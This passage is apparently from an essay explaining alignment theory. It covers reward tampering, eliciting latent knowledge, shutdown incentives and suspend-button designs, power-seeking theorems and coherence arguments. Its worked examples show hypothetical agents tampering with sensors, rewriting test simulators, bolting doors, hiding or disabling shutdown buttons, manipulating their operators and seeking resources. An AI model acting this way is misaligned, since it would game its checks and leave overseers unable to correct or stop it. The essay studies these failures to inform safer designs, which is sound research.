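Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which the answers' true scores are independent draws from a normal distribution. They prove that the gain from optimisation can't exceed

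$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Comparisons tell the system only about the answers they involve, so M comparisons give it at most 2M candidates to choose among, and the best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Stronger selection stops helping once K passes ln(1 + 2pM). The bound explains why the gain levels off, but not why it would fall.

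Their measurements also make the proxies look better than they would in practice, because they found each proxy's peak by checking the true scores, which developers normally can't do. A developer who sees only the proxy score will see it keep rising and won't know when to stop. Neither they nor Gao and colleagues used human judges, whose mistakes are likely to be more systematic than those of a reward model with random noise added.

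### The world, the sensor and the signal

Mickey also has to decide what the scoring function applies to. Suppose a wire carries the float's reading to a memory cell, where the broom collects it as a reward. The broom could maximise the number in the memory cell, the reading on the float or the fullness of the cauldron. The table gives the score of three situations under each choice.

| What the broom scores | Cauldron full | Cauldron empty, float tied up | Cauldron empty, memory cell overwritten |
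|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the memory cell | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading on the float | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| State of the cauldron | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row gives Mickey what he wants, but it is also the hardest to program, because the broom can learn about the state of the cauldron only through instruments like the float.

Even a very simple search can find a way to score well without achieving the goal. A note to MIRI's transcript describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. The winning design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio, picked up an oscillating signal from the test equipment and played it back. In a hypothetical case from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and gets a higher score for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety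 tests. The agent raises the thresholds at which the grid shuts itself down for protection, which reduces the number of outages, and then rewrites the simulator so the tests still pass.

Dewey's observation-utility agents, which he set out in *Learning What to Value* (2011), avoid the first row of the table. Write h for a complete history of the agent's actions and observations. Dewey's agent chooses the action with the highest value of

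$$\sum_h P(h \mid a)\, U(h)$$

A reward-maximising agent is the special case in which U(h) is the sum of the rewards in the history. Dewey's U can be any function of the history, which includes the agent's own actions, so it can give a low score to a history in which the broom ties up the float and then reads a 1. But someone has to write a function that recognises every such trick. Dewey's answer was to have the agent learn U by averaging over many candidate functions, weighting each by how probable the history makes it.

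In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed these problems with diagrams whose arrows show how variables in the agent's situation affect one another. An agent can have a motive to interfere with a variable if a path of arrows leads from its action through that variable to its score. Planning with the current reward function removes the path through changes to that function. While the function is still being learned, though, another path may remain through people's feedback, because the agent might steer them towards answers that are easy to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues propose removing this path by using learning rules whose conclusions the agent's actions can't influence.

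The agent can also raise its score by manipulating its sensors. The proposed remedy is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the state of the world instead of to the raw readings. The designers then need to know which part of the predictor's internal state represents the water in the cauldron, but in a learned predictor that state may be a long list of unlabeled numbers.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes this difficulty. In its example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault with too much machinery for people to operate. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence of actions, people rate the forecasts, and a search returns the sequence with the best rating. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and leave a picture of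 it in front of the camera. When either kind works as planned, the camera shows the same thing, so people give the same rating. If the locks fail 1% of the time and the picture fails 0.1% of the time, the picture gets the better rating and the search chooses it.

The predictor probably has to track the real diamond to forecast the camera's view this accurately. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a second network, called a reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. The search could then maximise the reporter's answer instead of the video's rating.

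People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. One possible reporter translates what the predictor represents about the diamond, and another works out what a person watching the video would believe. Both answer every training question correctly, but when a picture covers the camera, the first reports that the diamond is gone and the second reports that it is safe. Christiano and colleagues consider many ways to favour the first reporter, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or slow to run, and for each they describe a situation in which training might still produce the second. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so these counterexamples don't show how often ordinary training would go wrong.

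Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent would discover for itself that its reward can differ from what the reward is meant to measure. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well things are going in the world, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. Everything the agent has observed is consistent with the reward being either the number on the box or the number in front of the camera. The agent can test this by putting a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward becomes 1, its best plan is to keep the card there and make sure that nobody can ever remove it. Cohen and colleagues think this could be disastrous, because an agent can always use more resources to make the card a little more secure.

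A rough calculation shows why the test would be attractive. Suppose the agent currently gets a reward of 0.8 per step, expects to run for a million more steps and gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.1. By running the test, it loses at most one step's reward and has a one-in-ten chance of gaining 0.2 on every later step, so the expected gain is about 20,000. If it planned only 20 steps ahead, the expected gain would be about 0.4, which might not make up for that loss.

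The argument also depends on several other assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses at least as well as people do and weigh the value of experiments rationally. It must not start out strongly convinced that the number on the box is what counts. It must also have some way to take control of the reward and be able to defeat people who try to stop it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that almost all of these assumptions can be disputed or might be avoidable, and a short planning horizon is one way to avoid the conclusion.

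Alex Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) challenges a more basic assumption, that an agent trained with rewards will plan to get more of them. Turner argues that a reward during training strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action, and that the trained network may never represent the reward. An agent that earned its rewards by improving the number on the box might keep doing that and ignore the card. If he is right, the argument by Cohen and colleagues applies to AIXI and to any system that explicitly searches for actions with a high predicted reward, but applying it to a trained network would first require showing that the network makes such a search.

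## Why would maximising a score lead a system to gather resources or resist shutdown?

Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose task is to fetch milk from the supermarket. It knows two routes, one much safer than the other. If it maximises the probability of returning with milk, it takes the safer route, because it can't bring back milk if it is wrecked on the way. It does this even though nobody gave it a fear of death, a point made in MIRI's transcript, which retells the example.

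### Staying switched on

The system treats an off switch like a dangerous road in its calculation. Suppose the broom predicts a 20% chance that Mickey will switch it off before it has poured anything. It has a 99% chance of filling the cauldron if it keeps running, and no chance if it is stopped. Pouring straight away therefore has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792. Bolting the workshop door first would cut the chance of a shutdown to 1%, but the delay would lower the score by 0.01. The expected score would then be 0.99 × 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.970, so the broom bolts the door.

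More generally, let V_on be the expected score if the system keeps running and V_off the expected score if someone switches it off. An action that lowers the probability of shutdown by δ, at a cost of k, raises the expected score whenever

$$\delta\,(V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}}) > k$$

The scoring function doesn't include survival, and the inequality can also favour shutdown. If Mickey always filled the cauldron himself after stopping a broom, and did so more reliably than the broom, V_off would exceed V_on and the broom would score higher by getting him to stop it.

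Extra resources can raise the score too. In Yudkowsky's lecture, Mickey discovers that the broom has built more brooms, which will fill the cauldron if anything happens to the original. If each of two brooms independently fails 1% of the time, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the expected score rises from 0.99 to 0.9999. Building another broom is therefore the best action even if the broom has no urge to reproduce. Water, tools and computing time can also make success more likely, and Mickey's scoring function doesn't deduct points for acquiring them.

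Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that this reasoning applies to a wide range of goals. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means would help achieve most final goals in most situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, acquiring resources, better technology, greater intelligence and keeping the agent's current goals unchanged.

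Goal preservation matters because people may want to correct a system without switching it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that a system may learn that its programmers meant to give it a different scoring function and still have reason to stop them from installing it, because its present function usually gives the change a low score. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objects that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal can no longer fail at it. This may be right about rationality, but the system can still have reason to resist, because it evaluates the change before it happens, using the function it has then.

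### A button that changes the score

Mickey could install a suspend button and rewrite the scoring function to account for it. In a version that Yudkowsky and Soares both discuss, a full cauldron scores 1 while the button is off, a suspended broom scores 1 while the button is on, and everything else scores 0. Defining "suspended" is hard, because the broom might suspend itself after building a helper that keeps pouring. But even with a perfect definition, the score depends on whether Mickey presses the button, and the broom can influence that.

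In the table below, the broom fills the cauldron with probability 0.99 if nobody presses the button. Hiding the button lowers the score by 0.005, as does setting fire to the curtains to alarm Mickey. The last three columns give each action's expected score when suspension after a press is worth 0.5, 0.99 or 1.

| Action | Chance of a press | Suspension worth 0.5 | Suspension worth 0.99 | Suspension worth 1 |
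|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour | 0.1 | 0.941 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Hide the button, then pour | 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Set fire to the curtains, then pour | 0.9 | 0.544 | 0.985 | 0.994 |

If suspension is worth only 0.5, the broom hides the button. If it is worth 1, as in the version above, the broom sets fire to the curtains, because getting itself suspended is easier than filling a cauldron. Soares and colleagues prove that any costly action that changes the chance of a press is worthwhile at some value of suspension, a low enough one if the action makes a press less likely and a high enough one if it makes a press more likely. They warn that a system unable to reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to get its programmers to press it.

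At 0.99, being suspended and carrying on are worth the same, so the broom just pours. But Mickey can't settle on this number in advance, because the chance of filling the cauldron can change. If a bucket breaks and that chance falls to 0.6, a suspension worth 0.99 is again better than carrying on. The broom then has a reason to get itself suspended, even if that puts the curtains at risk.

### Compensating for the difference

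The next version calculates the compensation instead of fixing it:

$$U_{\text{switch}} = \begin{cases} U_{\text{normal}} & \text{if the button is off} \\ U_{\text{suspend}} + \theta & \text{if the button is on} \end{cases}$$

$$\theta = \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{normal}} \mid a] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{suspend}} \mid a]$$

The term θ (theta) is the best score available from normal operation minus the best score available from suspension. Adding it makes a press worth exactly as much as no press. To keep the two equal when circumstances change, the system has to recalculate θ for the situation each action leads to.

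*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed an early form of this for an AI with explosives attached and a person holding the detonator. An AI that scores an explosion as highly as its own success has no reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong proved that the probability of the event that decides between the two cases doesn't affect the AI's choices before that event. He preferred to use a quantum measurement as the event because its probability stays constant. If the AI could work out beforehand that one result was impossible, the correction might require dividing zero by zero.

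The trouble comes from the same independence. Let p be the probability of a press after some action, N the best expected score from normal operation after that action, and S the best expected score from suspension. Then θ is N − S, and the action's expected score is

$$(1-p)\,N + p\,(S + N - S) = N$$

Both p and S cancel, so the system ranks its actions by how well they would turn out if nobody pressed the button. A system that was certain nobody would ever press it would rank them the same way.

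Suppose the broom could cut the wire from the button and use it to mend a leaking bucket. This raises N from 0.99 to 0.991 but lowers S from 1 to 0, because the broom will no longer receive the signal to suspend itself. θ rises from −0.01 to 0.991, which offsets the whole loss in S, so the broom cuts the wire. Yudkowsky describes this offset as an equal and opposite reaction to anything the system does that affects its own suspension. Even when the wire has no other use, the broom has no reason to repair a break in it. According to MIRI's transcript, such a system would also approve a software update that deletes the button's code as dead code, and might build helpers that ignore the button.

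If suspension had been worth a fixed 0.99, the broom would have kept the wire. Cutting it would have lowered the expected score from 0.99 to about 0.89, because a press would then earn nothing. The score for obeying a press gave the broom a reason to maintain the button, and θ removes both that reason and the motive to manipulate Mickey.

In the 2017 talk, Soares wanted a design in which operators can switch between the two scoring functions, the system has no incentive to control which one is active, and it has an incentive to keep the switch working. He knew of no design that met all three conditions. Yudkowsky describes another attempt, in which the system assumes some probability that the button will be pressed and follows the best policy for that probability. The policy must also make the assumed probability correct, and often no policy does both. For instance, a broom that expects no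 press might pour so wildly that Mickey presses the button, while one that expects a press might stand so still that he doesn't.

Soares and colleagues reject the seemingly simpler option of penalising the system for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. The system would still gain from changing the programmers' minds, so it would have reason to search for methods that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. They think it is a mistake to run a program that looks for ways to defeat its makers, even if the search is likely to fail.

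### Counting scoring functions on a small graph

The argument so far has used one scoring function at a time, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a result about most scoring functions in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their main example, an agent can switch itself off for good or enter one of two rooms, which it can't leave. Each room has an entrance and two further spots. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay at either spot forever. In the left-hand room, it can stay at one spot forever but can occupy the other only every second step. Including the starting point and the off state, the example has eight states.

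Suppose one state in the graph scores 1, the others score 0, and the agent maximises its average score over unlimited time. The best action depends on which state scores 1. If it is the off state, shutdown is best. If it is any of the four further spots, entering a room is best. The other three states make no difference, because the agent only passes through them. Avoiding shutdown is therefore best in four cases and shutdown in one.

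The theorem's "most" generalises this count. Shuffling a scoring function's scores among the states in every possible way produces a family of functions. Avoiding shutdown is optimal for "most" scoring functions if, in every such family, it is the only optimal choice for at least half of the functions, leaving aside those for which avoidance and shutdown are both optimal. Turner and colleagues state that this gives each function in a family equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some than others.

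The proof takes any scoring function that makes shutdown the only best choice and swaps the off state's score with that of a spot where the agent can stay. The new function makes entering that spot's room the only best choice. Different functions stay different after the swap, so the functions that favour shutdown can't outnumber the rest. The general theorem applies, roughly, when the long-run possibilities on one side of a choice include a relabelled copy of those on the other.

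The majority can be larger when one side has more options. In a follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved that avoiding shutdown in a similar small graph is optimal for at least three-quarters of the scoring functions in every family. They suggest that dying at once might be optimal for Pac-Man under as few as one in a million scoring functions.

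Turner and colleagues also define the power an agent has in a state s:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[\,V^*_R(s) - R(s)\,\big]$$

Here R is a scoring function drawn from some distribution, V* is the highest total the agent can get from s onwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later scores count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the score of the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit. If every state's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and each of the two further spots in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

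Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many possible goals, and gaining it need not harm anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources to the detriment of others. They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes power from other agents.

### What random goals do and don't favour

Gallow asks a similar question in *Instrumental Divergence* about an agent that scores whole possible worlds. Each world's score is random and independent of the others, and the agent maximises its expected score. A world includes the agent's own choices, so an agent that likes calculating the digits of π can also dislike interrupting the work to seize resources. Gallow considers Turner and colleagues' model too coarse because it leaves out such preferences.

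Under these assumptions, random goals are equally likely to favour either of any two actions. When there are more options or later choices, the agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve its goals or allow more choices later. Suppose it can take today's prize or wait and choose from nine others. If all ten scores come from the same distribution, today's prize has the highest score only 10% of the time, so the agent waits the other 90%.

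Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues about options, but finds no general bias towards survival or resources. In one of his examples, an agent can choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which any survivor faces the same choice again. More plans begin with pulling the trigger, so randomly chosen goals tend to favour it. In another example, a robot that must deliver milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and accumulate resources, since that would delay the milk.

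The roulette game separates survival from having choices, which usually go together. Its safe option keeps the agent alive but removes its choices, whereas shutting down a working AI system normally ends both. The milk example seems harder to answer, because it shows that something can be useful to have but not worth what the system must give up to get it, which is k in the inequality above. Whether a system gathers resources therefore depends on the size of k, which can't be derived from a general theorem about goals.

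Gallow accepts that a bias towards preserving its goals might make an agent resist a shutdown meant to change them. He doesn't think this makes catastrophe the default outcome, since something "more likely than the alternative" may still be very unlikely.

### How much power, and whose goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual thesis, that some means are useful for many goals, falls far short of showing that AI systems would disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Showing that an agent would avoid shutdown is not enough, since it might do so to save the whales.

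Within the model, a scruple of this kind restrains the system only if it is part of the scoring function or changes the predicted results. So the bank robbery example again raises the question of how much of what people value the function includes. Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't address this, because it compares actions by the options they keep open and doesn't cover how much harm an agent would accept to keep them open.

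Thorstad also shows that the count depends heavily on how a modeller draws the graph. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most scoring functions favour entering it. Either designers can tempt dangerous agents into Dreamland, or agents would treat its states as much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what agents would choose.

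This seems a serious objection to counting, but it doesn't affect the reasoning about the broom. Every state in Dreamland leaves the cauldron empty and scores 0, so the broom avoids Dreamland for the same reason it avoids the off switch. The calculation doesn't need the theorem when the scoring function is known, and the theorem matters only when nobody knows what the function will be.

Thorstad's last objection concerns an agent whose scores favour shutdown. Suppose it gives 3 to the off state, 2 to each further spot on the left, 1 to each on the right and 0 elsewhere, so it shuts itself down. Only about 19% of the ways of shuffling those eight scores make shutdown the single best choice in the long run, but this doesn't mean the agent could easily have had other goals. Thorstad uses his own values as a comparison. He gives helping an old lady across the road a score of 1 and robbing her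 −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but his upbringing could not easily have produced it.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is then about how training selects goals, and neither the theorem nor the example of the old lady can settle that.

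### From optimal policies to trained systems

The original theorem covers only exactly optimal policies in environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expected its main conclusions to hold more broadly. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a chapter extending the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

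But Turner's essay of the same year, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, argues that a trained network may not pursue reward at all. The original theorem is about what would be optimal for each reward function. If the essay is right, counting reward functions is little help in predicting what a trained network will do. A more useful count would cover the networks that training might produce, weighted by how likely each one is.

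### What the argument needs

By the inequality, a system has a reason to resist shutdown only if its predictor represents the shutdown and gives it different probabilities after different actions. If the broom's predictor always forecasts that the broom will keep running, δ is zero for every plan, and the broom has no reason to bolt the door. Forecasting that the pouring stops when Mickey reaches the switch is enough to represent the shutdown, so the predictor doesn't need a concept of death.

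To resist shutdown, a system's search must also reach a plan that changes the probability of shutdown. Soares and colleagues note that programmers can easily make simple systems stop at the press of a button, but this becomes difficult once a system is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating its programmers or building a successor without a button. One proposal in MIRI's transcript is to restrict a system to a few approved subjects that don't include its own shutdown. This protects people only while the restriction holds for everything the system does, including any helpers it builds.

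Finally, the score must depend on what happens after the shutdown. If the broom's score depends only on whether the cauldron is full at noon, a shutdown at one o'clock doesn't affect the score, though a shutdown at eleven still does. Scoring a shorter period can reduce the gain from staying on so much that bolting the door is no longer worth the delay. A system that scores only its next reply gains nothing from being able to write another.

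## Why do alignment arguments start from this model, and is the choice justified?

Nearly every argument so far has assumed a system that predicts outcomes, scores them and picks the action with the highest expected score. Researchers defend this starting point in three ways. The first is that people should solve a problem for an ideal machine before they worry about real ones. The second is that a system without a consistent scoring function will waste resources, so capable systems will act as if they had one. The third is that a system could reliably achieve difficult goals only by searching for plans that work.

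### Starting with an unlimited computer

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton, had to contain a person. He reasoned that a calculation follows a fixed course, but a chess opponent may do anything at each turn, so no machine could play the game. The Turk did hide a person, but Poe was wrong about machines. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by working backwards from the end of every possible game. He estimated there were about 10^120 games to check, so he also discussed approximations. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

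Yudkowsky tells this story to explain why he asks what people could do with an unlimited computer, even though one will never exist. Poe did not understand what kind of problem chess was. After Shannon, people did, and they "merely" needed faster algorithms, which took another 47 years. If nobody could write a program for a task even with an unlimited computer, then people are confused about the task, and faster hardware won't fix that. Soares says nobody could write such a program for putting a strawberry on a plate without side effects.

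An exact model also makes mistakes easier to find. The θ correction for the suspend button was precise enough for people to prove that it removes the broom's reason to keep the button working. Nobody could have refuted a vague plan to train the broom to be cooperative. The model also lets people predict some things about systems more capable than themselves. Anyone who could foresee every move of a strong chess program could play as well as it does, but even a beginner can safely predict that it will win.

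However, assuming unlimited computing power can make a problem look solved when it isn't. In an example from Yudkowsky's talk, a program that plays tic-tac-toe must check that a new version also plays perfectly before replacing itself with it. With enough computing power, it can simulate the new version's reply to every possible move, which Yudkowsky calls cheating. This works only if the new version is simple enough for the old one to simulate in full, so the method can't be used to check a successor smarter than the original program.

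Assuming unlimited computing can also create problems that a real system wouldn't have. An ideal search finds every flaw in a scoring function, including flaws that a bounded search with a sensible candidate generator would almost never reach. If an ideal broom floods the workshop, we know that its scoring function permits flooding, but how likely a real broom is to find that plan depends on the parts that the idealisation removed. Yudkowsky thinks designers should plan for the ideal case anyway, because running a search for harmful plans is a mistake even if it finds none. Soares and colleagues reject penalties for deception for the same reason. This is a reasonable rule for engineers, but it isn't a forecast of what weaker systems will do.

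### Circular preferences and lost pennies

Suppose a traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. She starts in Berkeley, and each taxi ride costs $10. She pays to go to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley. She is now where she started with $30 less, and she will keep going round until her money runs out. Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that someone accepts one at a time, although together they leave that person worse off.

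Yudkowsky's other example goes back to the economist Maurice Allais. Most people would rather have $1 million for certain than a 90% chance of $5 million. Most would also rather have a 45% chance of $5 million than a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing scores 0, the first preference means that

$$U(\$1\text{m}) > 0.9\,U(\$5\text{m})$$

Halving both sides gives 0.5 U($1m) > 0.45 U($5m), which contradicts the second preference. No scoring function fits both.

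These preferences can also cost money. The second choice is the same as flipping a coin, getting nothing on tails and facing the first choice on heads. Suppose a switch determines which option the person gets on heads, and it is set to the certain million. Before the flip, the person pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin comes up heads, they pay another penny to move it back.

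In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, four axioms define consistent preferences between gambles, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities.

| Axiom | Requirement for any gambles L, M and N |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or finds them equally good |
| Transitivity | If L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N |
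| Continuity | If L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M |
| Independence | L is at least as good as M exactly when a chance p of L, and otherwise N, is at least as good as the same chance of M, and otherwise N |

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a scoring function U for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected score. We can construct U by scoring the worst outcome 0 and the best 1. If the broom is indifferent between a half-full cauldron and a gamble with a 40% chance of a full one and a 60% chance of an empty one, the half-full cauldron scores 0.4. The traveller violates transitivity, and the people in Allais's example violate independence.

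Yudkowsky concludes that agents advanced enough to have stopped wasting resources in such ways will behave as if they had consistent probabilities and a consistent utility function. He therefore discusses future systems in these terms, however people train them.

Losing money isn't part of the theorem itself. The money pumps are supposed to show why an agent would come to obey the axioms, but they don't always succeed. A person who foresees the second penny can refuse to pay the first, and so lose nothing, even though no scoring function fits their preferences. *Ideal agent*, a reference page from the agent-theory research group Dovetail, adds that the theorem covers a collection of independent choices and leaves out behaviour over time.

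### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that Yudkowsky's conclusion is too easy to satisfy. The bottle cap was given a score of 1 for behaving exactly as it does and 0 for anything else, and the same can be done for any system, even a robot that only twitches. The traveller may also be maximising a score, such as the number of times she goes round the three cities in a day, in which case she got what she wanted for her $30.

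*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about a policy that picks its actions at random. A theorem of this kind may assign the policy a utility function and a set of beliefs, even though nobody had to build in either one to make it act randomly. Saying that a system behaves as if it had a utility function therefore rules out no behaviour and gives no reason to expect floods or bolted doors.

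The usual reply is to restrict what the function may score. Yudkowsky gives the example of a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and cares only about saving lives. If she pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one child while turning down equipment that would save a life for every $100,000, she could save ten people instead by moving the money. If no such change would save more lives, there must be some price per life below which she funds everything and above which she funds nothing. An observer can test this because they have fixed in advance what counts as a good result.

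Another way to restrict the function is to limit its length. A function that lists what the system does in every situation is as long as the list, so it makes the system no easier to predict. A function that scores only the state of the cauldron is short and can be used to predict what the system will do in situations nobody has seen. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argued in 2021 that an agent that already cares about the world, but somewhat inconsistently, does better by its own standards if it removes the inconsistencies, so agents may become more coherent over time.

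These replies restore the argument's force by adding the premise that the system's goals are fairly simple and concern outcomes in the world. This may well be true of systems that people build to get things done. But then the reason to believe it comes mainly from how people build and train such systems rather than from the theorem.

### Preferences with gaps

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged a different part of the argument. Suppose the broom has no preference between filling the cauldron and sweeping the stairs. It prefers filling the cauldron and polishing the bucket to only filling the cauldron, but it still has no preference between filling and polishing together and sweeping. Filling and sweeping can't be equally good to the broom, because the small improvement would then break the tie. This gap in its preferences violates completeness.

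This seems to expose the broom to a loss. Suppose its job is filling and polishing. If it is offered sweeping instead, it accepts, since it has no reason to refuse. If it is then offered filling without polishing, it accepts again, and has now given up a better job for a worse one. Thornley answers that the broom can follow a rule of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. It has given up filling and polishing, so it refuses plain filling and keeps sweeping. This avoids the loss, though the gap in its preferences remains. Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else be exploitable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed completeness.

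This broom still behaves as if its preferences were complete, because its choices fit a ranking with sweeping at the top. But that ranking depends on which offers it happened to receive first. The gap also has a measurable effect. Before either swap, the broom won't give up anything to move from filling to sweeping or back, even if someone adds a small bonus to either job.

John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a stronger reply in 2023, arguing that an agent with gaps in its preferences can have reason to fill them. Suppose sweeping also has an improved version, and the offer the broom gets is chosen by a coin flip.

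| Coin | Present job | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Fill | Sweep, improved |
| Tails | Sweep | Fill, improved |

If the broom swaps only when it prefers the new job, it never swaps, and it ends up with plain filling or plain sweeping, each with probability 0.5. If it commits in advance to always swapping, it ends up with improved filling or improved sweeping, with the same probabilities, which is better by its own standards. It then acts as if it preferred improved sweeping to filling and improved filling to sweeping.

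This shows that some gaps put the agent at a disadvantage when it expects certain offers. It doesn't show that every gap would close, and the broom can get the gain by planning ahead without changing what it prefers. Designers might therefore be able to leave out completeness, at least in part.

### Hard goals and the search for plans

The remaining defence doesn't depend on axioms. Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, debated it in written conversations in 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model.

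Yudkowsky argued that reality is complicated, so even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour that changes with the circumstances. A rulebook that covered every case would be too long for anyone to write. He thought the task itself therefore requires choosing actions by their consequences, whatever kind of system does it. He compared a powerful planner to a time machine that outputs whatever will in fact result in more paperclips. The time machine has no mind, but its outputs would be just as dangerous as the planner's.

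Ngo thought that capability and the pursuit of goals could come apart. An AI trained to prove theorems might become far better at it than people without wanting anything to happen in the world. Humans seek power, on his account, partly because evolution trained them in surroundings that rewarded it, and networks that learn from mathematics or scientific data get no such training. He cited GPT-3, which could do some reasoning but showed little sign of pursuing goals. (Developers have since built agents out of language models, so this example carries less weight than it did.)

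Yudkowsky partly agreed about theorem-proving, which he thought a system might manage by combining a huge memory for shallow patterns with a deep search. He didn't think this would work for science, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment already means choosing actions by their consequences. He compared the two abilities to driving red cars and driving blue cars, because a system trained only on red cars will learn something very close to what it needs for blue ones.

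Ngo then described a system that receives a description of a situation and a goal, and writes a plan for getting from one to the other. He asked whether it is really the same kind of thing as an agent that tries to achieve goals in its own situation. Yudkowsky accepted that the distinction made sense and that such a system might be somewhat less dangerous, but he doubted that training would reliably produce one. He also warned that a plan that harms its readers in the imagined situation might harm them in the real one. Like the model, Ngo's planner has an outcome predictor and a search, but the user supplies its scoring function each time. So even if difficult tasks require search, more argument is needed to show that a system will have a lasting goal of its own.

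The two also disagreed about evidence. Ngo asked which new predictions expected utility theory had got right, since a deep theory should have some. Yudkowsky replied that its predictions mostly sound like common sense, for instance that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect to happen. He added that there were only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans. With so few examples, the theory's good fit to them after the fact is weak evidence for claims about networks that arise differently.

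Yudkowsky's own description of a cat weakens the argument that a system must be searching because it succeeds. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, its brain changes in many small ways. The next time, these adjusted patterns can combine to catch the mouse without the cat searching through any options. Much of the selection of actions by their results happened earlier, during learning. The bottle cap's designer likewise did the searching beforehand. Success at a hard task is good evidence of a search somewhere in the system's history. Whether the finished system also searches depends on how new its problems are, because earlier selection can't have prepared it for everything.

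### What a capable agent must know

Richens and colleagues made part of this argument exact by proving that an agent able to achieve enough different goals must have learned how its world works, whatever its design or training. This result counts against the hope of some earlier researchers to avoid learned models altogether. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to it directly.

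The agent's world has a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities for what each action does. The agent sees the state and receives a goal, such as "reach the well, then the cauldron" or a choice between two such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

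The proof extracts the world's probabilities by asking the agent to choose. Suppose each bucket the broom throws has a 70% chance of landing in the cauldron, and an observer wants to learn this figure from the broom's behaviour. The observer gives it this goal: either hop left and then have at most k of the next ten throws land, or hop right and then have more than k land. When k is 6, more than six throws will land with probability 0.65, so an optimal broom hops right. When k is 7, at most seven will land with probability 0.62, so it hops left. The switch at 7 out of 10 reveals the 70%. By repeating this for every state, action and result, the observer can reconstruct the whole predictor without looking inside the broom. The error in each probability P is at most

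$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

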